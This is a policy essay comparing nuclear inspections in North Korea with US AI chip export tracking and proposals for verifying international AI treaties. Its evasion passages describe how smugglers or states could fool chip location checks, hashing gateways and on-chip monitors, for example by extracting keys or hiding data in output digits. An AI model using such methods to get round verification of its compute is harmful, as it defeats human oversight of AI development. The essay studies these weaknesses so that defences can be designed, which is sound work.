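The samples showed that something was missing but not where it was. For that, the IAEA used information from what Blix called "a third party". North Korea identified the third party as the United States. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the laboratory and saw what looked like a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor, apparently designed for nuclear waste, which landscaping had since hidden. Later pictures showed workers covering a second site with earth, removing the road and planting trees. (The officials had also visited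 another suspected waste site in September and found nothing nuclear there, so not every lead was good.)

Looking for waste made sense because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste (IAEA (1993)). The second site's layout also closely resembled a waste site near Baghdad that the agency's inspectors knew, so they could compare the pictures with it.

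### The pictures before the Board

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection of both sites, the IAEA's first such request for undeclared sites. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The IAEA answered that its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, and that it could not ignore what it knew about the sites (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

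Later that month the agency's Board of Governors, which represents its member states, met in closed session. Staff explained the inconsistencies and then showed the satellite pictures, including the waste site before and after it was disguised. On 25 February the Board agreed without a vote to call for access to both sites.

North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It called the American intelligence fabricated and said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States". On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

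North Korea had a fair objection to the source of the pictures, since Washington was its enemy and had decided which ones to release, and the governments on the Board could not take their own. But the Board needed the pictures only as good reason to inspect, not as proof of hidden plutonium. The breach it found in April was North Korea's refusal to cooperate and allow access. If the buildings had been ordinary military stores, an inspection could have shown that the pictures were misleading. Blix had offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets during the visit.

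The use of national intelligence in North Korea is more defensible than the radio interception in Iraq. Inspectors had their own evidence, the Board saw the borrowed pictures itself, and an inspection on the ground could test them. These safeguards could justify an inspection, but North Korea could still refuse one, and it kept the inspectors out of both sites.

### Borrowed and bought evidence at the IAEA

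The IAEA still accepts information from governments and considers it alongside states' declarations, its own inspections and published sources. The best argument for doing so is still the one it made in 1993, that an inspectorate that knows a declaration is incomplete should not ignore a photograph of where the missing material might be.

The commercial images that the agency now buys avoid several of the problems it had with images lent by governments. The agency can show them to the accused government without revealing a secret satellite's capabilities, and other governments can buy their own images to check. But documents, intercepted messages and defectors' reports are not for sale in the same way, so the agency's members still have to trust its judgement of sources whose identity they may never learn.

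Even outsiders can now watch the site that North Korea covered with earth in 1992. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) reported new work there more than thirty years later. Finding out what North Korea buried would still require a sample from the ground.

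## Chip tracking rules and who controls them

No international agency inspects for smuggled AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces American export rules and relies on trade records, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers abroad. In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring a way to check where the most advanced chips go after export.

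### How the chips reach China

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity.

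In a common scheme, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports AI chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) described this scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

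The estimated total of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would be enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers by the standards of early 2026. The estimate could be far off, because researchers have to work from the little more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Suppose those schemes involved 50,000 chips (an invented figure). The total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggled chips remain hidden, but 500,000 if 90% do.

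Nvidia, an American company, makes the chips that smugglers most want. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

US officials had already hidden location trackers in some chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker works only until somebody finds it, and it cannot follow a chip that a smuggler has taken out of the box.

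### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, defines this as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Either a signed electronic signal or occasional visits by an auditor to count the chips would qualify. One mechanism is enough, and it has to work only "to the maximum extent practicable".

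The committee also gave the Commerce Department more time than the original bill had:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set rules for reporting failures and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
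| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if found appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the March text became law in December 2026, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030, if at all. These are maximum periods, so the department could move faster. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also fairly objects that the text calls for "periodic" visits without requiring surprise ones. UN inspectors in Iraq could arrive without notice, and chips are easier to move than missiles.

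The March version is stricter than the original bill in one respect. The original required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The March version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that stops responding would therefore have to be reported even if nobody knew why.

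Supporters tried to pass the act, along with two other bills, as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers thought the bills' chances had improved after news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving her any sensitive or confidential information.

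Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add all three bills to the defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. On 4 December the final text was still to come, so the definition and deadlines could change.

### What a quick reply proves

The best-known mechanism measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. A trusted server there sends one of them a new random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, much as a test-ban monitoring station signs its recordings, and returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

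The reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond, so in that time they can cover 2,000 km. They had to go there and back, which puts the chip at most 1,000 km away:

distance ≤ (200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds) / 2 = 1,000 km

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. A smuggler could shorten the delay by sending the signal by radio, which travels about 50% faster than light in fibre, but that would raise the maximum distance only to 1,500 km, still short of Hainan.

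The chip may well be much closer than 1,000 km, because cables take detours and every device on the route adds delay. The reply could have come from the next street, from Kuala Lumpur or from Jakarta. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, but only to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light in fibre, a 20-mile error corresponds to only a third of a millisecond of round-trip delay.

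If a chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 3,000 km away, far enough to be in Hong Kong, but it could also be in Singapore on a congested network. A slow reply therefore can't show by itself that anyone smuggled the chip, although the method can clear a chip of suspicion.

Relaying the signal does not help a smuggler, because a relay can only add delay. This is the method's main advantage over GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach inside most data centres. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the delay method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. The method depends on the private key staying in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

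Even a perfectly reliable location check would not show who was using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Singapore over the internet without moving any hardware. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The delay used to estimate the chip's location would be the same in both cases. The Commerce Department at least recognised this gap when it announced a separate rule on remote access on 16 November 2026.

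### What CSET found

In *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways of checking on exported chips: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software, and electronic location estimates. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and signal-delay checks, an electronic method, met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or could not be verified.

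They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. This strongly favors delay checks, the cheaper method, but a simulation can include only the tricks its designers have thought of, and smugglers would have a reason to find new ones. Feldgoise himself said that delay checks have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He recommends keeping visits as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

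Estimates cited by Transformer suggest that the basic system would be cheap. IAPS researchers thought the software update might cost under $1 million. They thought the network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. IAPS has promoted the method since 2024, so its estimates may be optimistic, but the system would still be cheap if it cost several times more.

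As Faisal describes the act, the Commerce Department could require location tracking or inventory monitoring. The act does not commit the government to either of the methods CSET favours, and CSET judged inventory software too easy to cheat. A department under pressure from exporters could therefore comply by choosing a weaker check.

### What Nvidia can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other trade groups had asked Congress for a technical review before passing any law.

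Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had given him a different answer in private. They had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", he said, but had never put it in writing. The magazine published his account on 12 November 2026 in *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

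Nvidia's own products support Foster's recollection, which would be weak evidence on its own because he wants the bill to pass. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in. The tool uses server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The company said it aimed to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

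This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it is still untested against evasion, because customers who install a free tool to manage their own data centres are not trying to fool it. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years, and the chips it covers are presumably the least likely to have been smuggled. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

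Nvidia says the signed reports also work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. But older hardware may not be the real obstacle, since researchers have demonstrated delay checks on the H100, an earlier Nvidia chip.

### Beijing's objections

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contained no backdoors and no "kill switches" for turning them off remotely. According to Transformer, the American tracking bill appeared to have added to China's concerns.

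A delay check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It does not give the server access to the data the chip is processing, and it reveals only the chip's rough location. But a Chinese buyer has to take the company's word that the software does nothing else, and the company answers to the US government, so the buyer would have reason to worry even if the software were harmless.

Location checks would make it harder for Chinese companies to get chips that Washington has banned, which gives Beijing another, less sympathetic reason to object. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

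Customers in other countries may matter more to Nvidia. If they distrust tracked chips, they could buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Transformer noted in 2025 that those competitors were still far behind in quality and scale, which limits this risk for now.

### Who owns, certifies, receives and judges

The buyer owns the chip and keeps it in its own building, often in a third country, while Nvidia writes the tracking software. Unlike a spy satellite, the system therefore needs help from people on the ground. A data centre can disconnect its chips at any time, but under the March text this would prompt a report to BIS.

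The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms are acceptable, and no international body or foreign government would certify them. CSET's four criteria could serve as a standard, but they only address whether a method works well enough. They would not assure a buyer in Malaysia that the software collects only location data. Providing similar assurance was a main purpose of certifying Open Skies cameras.

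Companies would hold most of the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says that the 2025 version gave government agencies no live feed and that companies would contact them only about credible evidence of a problem. Under the March text, BIS would also hear about chips that nobody could account for. Nvidia's tool is also meant to supply data for BIS audits. The March text would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

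BIS would decide whether a missing reply meant a smuggled chip or a broken cable, and the Justice Department could then prosecute. Other governments can bring their own cases, as Singapore did when it charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips sent on to the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the provisions Rehman quotes give them no right to see the American data or take part in the American decision, even when the chip is on their territory.

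## What the precedents imply for shared verification of AI chips

The American chip rules serve one government, which makes all the decisions. A treaty between rivals would need checks that both sides could trust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

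*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the computing a state declares was what the state said it was. The second, confirming that the state has no undeclared computing, is mostly a search for hidden buildings and chips, for which governments already have satellites and spies. Confirming a declaration requires data from inside a rival's data centre, and the history of seismometers and cameras is more useful for that task.

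### Sharing data without sharing secrets

The test-ban network can send every recording to every member because records of ground motion reveal little that the host wants to keep secret. Open Skies photographs revealed more, so the parties limited what the cameras could show before sharing the pictures. Parties to an agreement on AI chips should likewise limit what each instrument can reveal before deciding who receives its output.

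A full record of a training run would contain the model, the code and the data, which AI companies want to keep secret. Daley points out that even chip counts and network traffic could show a rival how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. He therefore wants operators to send only narrow reports of chip use to the jointly run secretariat. He also asks for what he calls filterability, meaning that the reporting channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. Russian monitors on an Open Skies flight exercised a similar right when they watched the operators work the cameras.

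In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, described a way to check a rival's computations without reading them. It works roughly like this:

1. As the data centre works, equipment calculates a short code, called a hash, from each piece of data. Anyone who has the data can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
2. The other side receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
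3. Later, the other side picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the data behind them to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Software there confirms that the data match the hashes, tests whether the work broke any rules, reports the result and deletes the data.

The operator cannot substitute innocent data afterwards, because the new data would produce a different hash. It also does not know in advance which records the other side will pick. If it has falsified one record in a thousand, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including at least one of the false records (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

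Seismic monitoring moved from short lists of measurements to whole waveforms that others could reanalyse, but the AI proposals go back to short outputs. Hashes make up for part of the loss, since the operator no longer chooses what the other side examines. However, a third country would receive a verdict without data to test it, because a hash can't be reanalysed the way a waveform can. Norwegian seismologists could examine for themselves the recordings behind the American accusation against China.

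Daley doubts that limiting what reports say would limit what a rival can learn from them. A series of notices saying only "compliant" could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. Governments would also have to worry about what a better AI system might infer from the same notices in five years. Open Skies limited image resolution to 30 cm, but no comparable limit exists for chip records. If governments respond by releasing less, the other side becomes more doubtful about compliance and asks for more access.

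Daley proposes testing the reporting channels for leaks, including under repeated queries, and limiting how long anyone may keep the data. Checking a few random records some time after the event would leak less than a live feed. But late checks have a serious drawback, which Daley also acknowledges. They may reveal a banned model only after a state has trained and copied it, when it is too late for a warning.

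The neutral data centre is also difficult because somebody has to supply its chips, and the other side has to believe that those chips do what the supplier says. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Certifying a chip

Engineers can check a seismometer against one of known accuracy and a camera by flying it over a test target, but neither method works well for an AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

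A seismometer also measures something outside itself, whereas a chip that reports on its own work is both the instrument and the thing under inspection. China could fear that an American designer had hidden a function in the chip, and the United States could fear that the Chinese owner, who has the chip in his building, had tampered with it. In either case, the chip might sign a false report with a valid signature.

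| | Seismic station | Open Skies camera | AI chip reporting on itself | Separate device on the cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | Ground motion | The ground from the air | Its own calculations | Data entering and leaving the building |
| Who can supply it? | Many countries | Commercial firms open to all parties | A few firms, mostly American | Potentially both sides |
| Can a rival examine it? | Yes | Yes | Not completely without destroying it | Yes, if designers keep it simple |
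| Does it exist? | Yes | Yes | Some security features do | Only as designs |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, make the most detailed case for putting the checks next to the chip. A second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, would monitor what the chip does and make statements about it that others could verify. They suggest three ways to get rivals to trust this processor. An international body could vet an existing design. The rivals could design a new one together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a backdoor harder to insert. Or each bloc could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Both blocs would still have to trust the case, so Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several cases, each from a different bloc. They hope this duplication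 would raise the cost of security only from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

A trusted design is no use if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie would therefore station representatives of each bloc in the factories, send finished processors to randomly chosen test sites, and take perhaps one device in a thousand for close examination. If somebody had slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be

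1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This is decent protection against large-scale cheating. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single rigged device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of sampling it is 0.1%. The inspectors in the factory and the random choice of test sites would therefore have to provide nearly all the protection against theft.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of this trouble. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and deploy them in as little as several months of concentrated work, compared with several years for new functions on the chip. Such a device needs to do only one or two simple jobs, so an older factory could make it, and both sides could supervise production or inspect the finished device.

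Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash the contents of each message and rewrite the parts that could carry a hidden signal, such as spare fields and exact timing. The hashes would leave through a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that sends a copy of the light down a second fibre. The operator could use this copy to confirm that only hashes had gone to the other side. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers that the gateway uses, so neither could control them. The design doesn't require both sides to trust any single processor, which is much the same idea that Sandia used in its 1988 system for treaty data.

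The gateway has gaps. Someone has to watch the building to make sure no cables bypass it. A banned training run could still take place inside, though getting the results out unseen would be hard. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator might hide data in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where an inspector would take it for noise. They also say their scheme cannot by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. That was a modest exception when they wrote, but AI agents now routinely use the internet.

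Baker and colleagues would not rely on any one method. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features on the chip
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. If each had a 30% chance of missing a violation (an invented figure) and the layers were independent, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times. But they are probably not fully independent. A government with loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and both kinds of off-chip device would probably need trusted computers to analyse their data. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress.

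The other problem is time. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip, are among the least developed. He cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Meanwhile, chipmaking may spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the new functions everywhere. Ansari estimates that the opportunity to do so will close between 2032 and 2036.

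He also argues that tampering need only leave traces that an inspector can find later, which is a lower standard than a tamper-proof chip. A well-equipped state laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but altering thousands would take an implausible amount of work. The test-ban network similarly relies on alarms in seismometer vaults to reveal tampering. The analogy is weaker for a backdoor built into an entire production run, which would leave no broken seal. Off-chip devices are therefore the better choice for a first agreement, even though they can measure less.

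### An imposed rule or a joint one

Norway receives other countries' seismic data in return for its own, and Russia could photograph Nebraska in exchange for letting others photograph Siberia. Iraq had no such bargain, because it had to admit inspectors after losing a war. The American location checks are far milder than those inspections but also one-sided, since Malaysia would get no right to ask about chips in Texas.

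The statistical evidence also favours reciprocity. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, September 2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, scored highest at 59. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles scored 54. Open Skies scored 36, which was above the average for agreements on high-risk weapons. The paper concluded that political symmetry between the parties explained the strongest systems better than the danger of the weapons did. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and the pattern may partly reflect that two equal powers are easier to organise than a hundred unequal ones. Still, the result fits the history of Open Skies, which lost much of its value to Russia once Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States.

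Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is symmetrical, at least between the United States and China, which would form its executive council and each have a veto. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval before a training run above 10²² operations began. If the treaty's technical body could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

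This plan would give China equal standing with the United States, which China lacks under American export law. Other countries would accept inspections under rules that these two could block or change. Austria complained of a similar imbalance in 1979, when only the superpowers had satellites. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that the two countries lead in AI, that a small council can act faster, and that it could admit more members later. The draft would also let the council disable chips remotely. Ansari observes that the IAEA has no power to turn off a country's reactors, and he expects countries that import chips to resist a similar power over their chips. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to agree would prevent the United States from disabling China's chips on its own, but the two could still agree to disable Brazil's.

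The alternative is a larger organisation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. The paper proposes a new AI inspectorate that would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. It would send inspectors automatically when the data looked abnormal, because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful friend. The idea is sensible, but the Soviet Union's opposition to automatic inspections in 1958 is a discouraging precedent.

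A clause forbidding interference with national monitoring would be less new in a multilateral AI treaty than they suggest, because the multilateral test-ban treaty contains one. They conclude that it would be new because every such clause in their data comes from a two-party treaty.

None of this helps if the leading country sees no reason to join, because verification cannot create an interest in restraint. Daley argues that if a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, the leader would gain nothing by warning its rival of its largest training runs. The superpowers could accept limits on missiles partly because neither expected to escape the other's missiles.

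Daley replies that few leaders can be sure their lead will last, and that an unsure leader may value warning of what its rival is doing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a shaky basis for planning permanent dominance, but they also think AI might soon speed up AI research, in which case six months could matter a great deal. They give a different reason for a leader to join, which is their belief that superintelligent AI built with present methods could kill everyone, including the winner's own citizens. That danger would give both sides the same interest only if both governments believed in it.

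The United States has been more willing to build shared verification systems than to be bound by them, which gives the sceptics some support. It helped create both the test-ban network and Open Skies while it led in the technology, but it has not ratified the test ban and has left Open Skies.

### Following one chip report

Suppose Northland and Southland, the invented neighbours, adopt the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Southland has a data centre with 1,000 chips like the H100. It reports that throughout June it used all of them to answer questions with existing models, which the treaty allows.

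Northland has reason to check Southland's report. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 such chips would need about two years (roughly 11,700 chip-days) to reach the limit, but a thousand could reach it in 12 days. The table takes Southland's report through the same steps as a recording that goes from the Norwegian array to the test-ban organisation's members.

| Step | Seismic recording | Southland's chip report | Does an equivalent exist yet? |
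|---|---|---|---|
| Certify | The host tests the station and an international team checks it | Both countries examine the gateway | No agreed specification and no certifying body |
| Measure | Seismometers record ground motion | The gateway captures traffic on every cable | A published design but no working device |
| Authenticate | A sealed device signs the data | The gateway hashes each record | Yes, the cryptography is mature |
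| Send | Data go through Norway to Vienna | Hashes go to a joint secretariat | Networks exist but the secretariat does not |
| Analyse | The data centre in Vienna combines many stations | A neutral data centre reruns a sample of the work | No neutral centre, and exact reruns are difficult |
| Cross-check | Stations in other countries record the same waves | Power meters, interviews and intelligence | Only in part |
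| Distribute | Every member can get the recordings | Members get a verdict and perhaps the hashes | No agreement on who receives what |
| Judge | Member states decide | A council or the parties decide | Only draft treaty texts |

The rerun is hard to interpret because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results each time. A mismatch in the last digits might come from cheating or from this normal variation. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to other researchers.

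However, Northland does not need to confirm every hour. If the checks account for 90% of June's 30,000 chip-days, 3,000 remain unexplained, and Southland would need about four months of such gaps to hide one banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of bookkeeping compute accounting. It works best if the parties add up the gaps across all of a country's data centres, because the country could split a run among several of them.

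The cross-check is the weakest step. North Korea could not stop stations in other countries from recording its nuclear tests, but a training run in Southland produces no comparable signal in Northland. A power meter might show that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or running one to answer questions. If Southland managed to make the gateway give a false reading, Northland would have no second instrument outside Southland to check it against. The gateway therefore has to be more trustworthy than any single seismometer in the test-ban network.

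### Building the missing steps

Baker found in 2023 that the strongest nuclear verification systems had all grown out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The early systems missed some major violations, while the strongest have had no known major failure. He recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments could extend quickly if they wanted to.

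American location checks might look like such a start, because they would give many chips a protected identity and an approximate location, both of which a treaty could use. The history of seismology is also somewhat encouraging, since the United States built its first worldwide seismic network for its own purposes and parts of it later joined a shared system. But Norway had agreed to host its American-funded array, whereas China objects to tracked chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but those problems may determine whether anyone accepts the technology.

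The Group of Scientific Experts seems a better model for a first step, because its members could test equipment together without promising to sign anything. Daley wants an AI version that works in short cycles instead of taking twenty years, and thinks it could begin with unofficial or parallel national exercises. For example, American and Chinese engineers could put a gateway on a small cluster and each try to sneak data past it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
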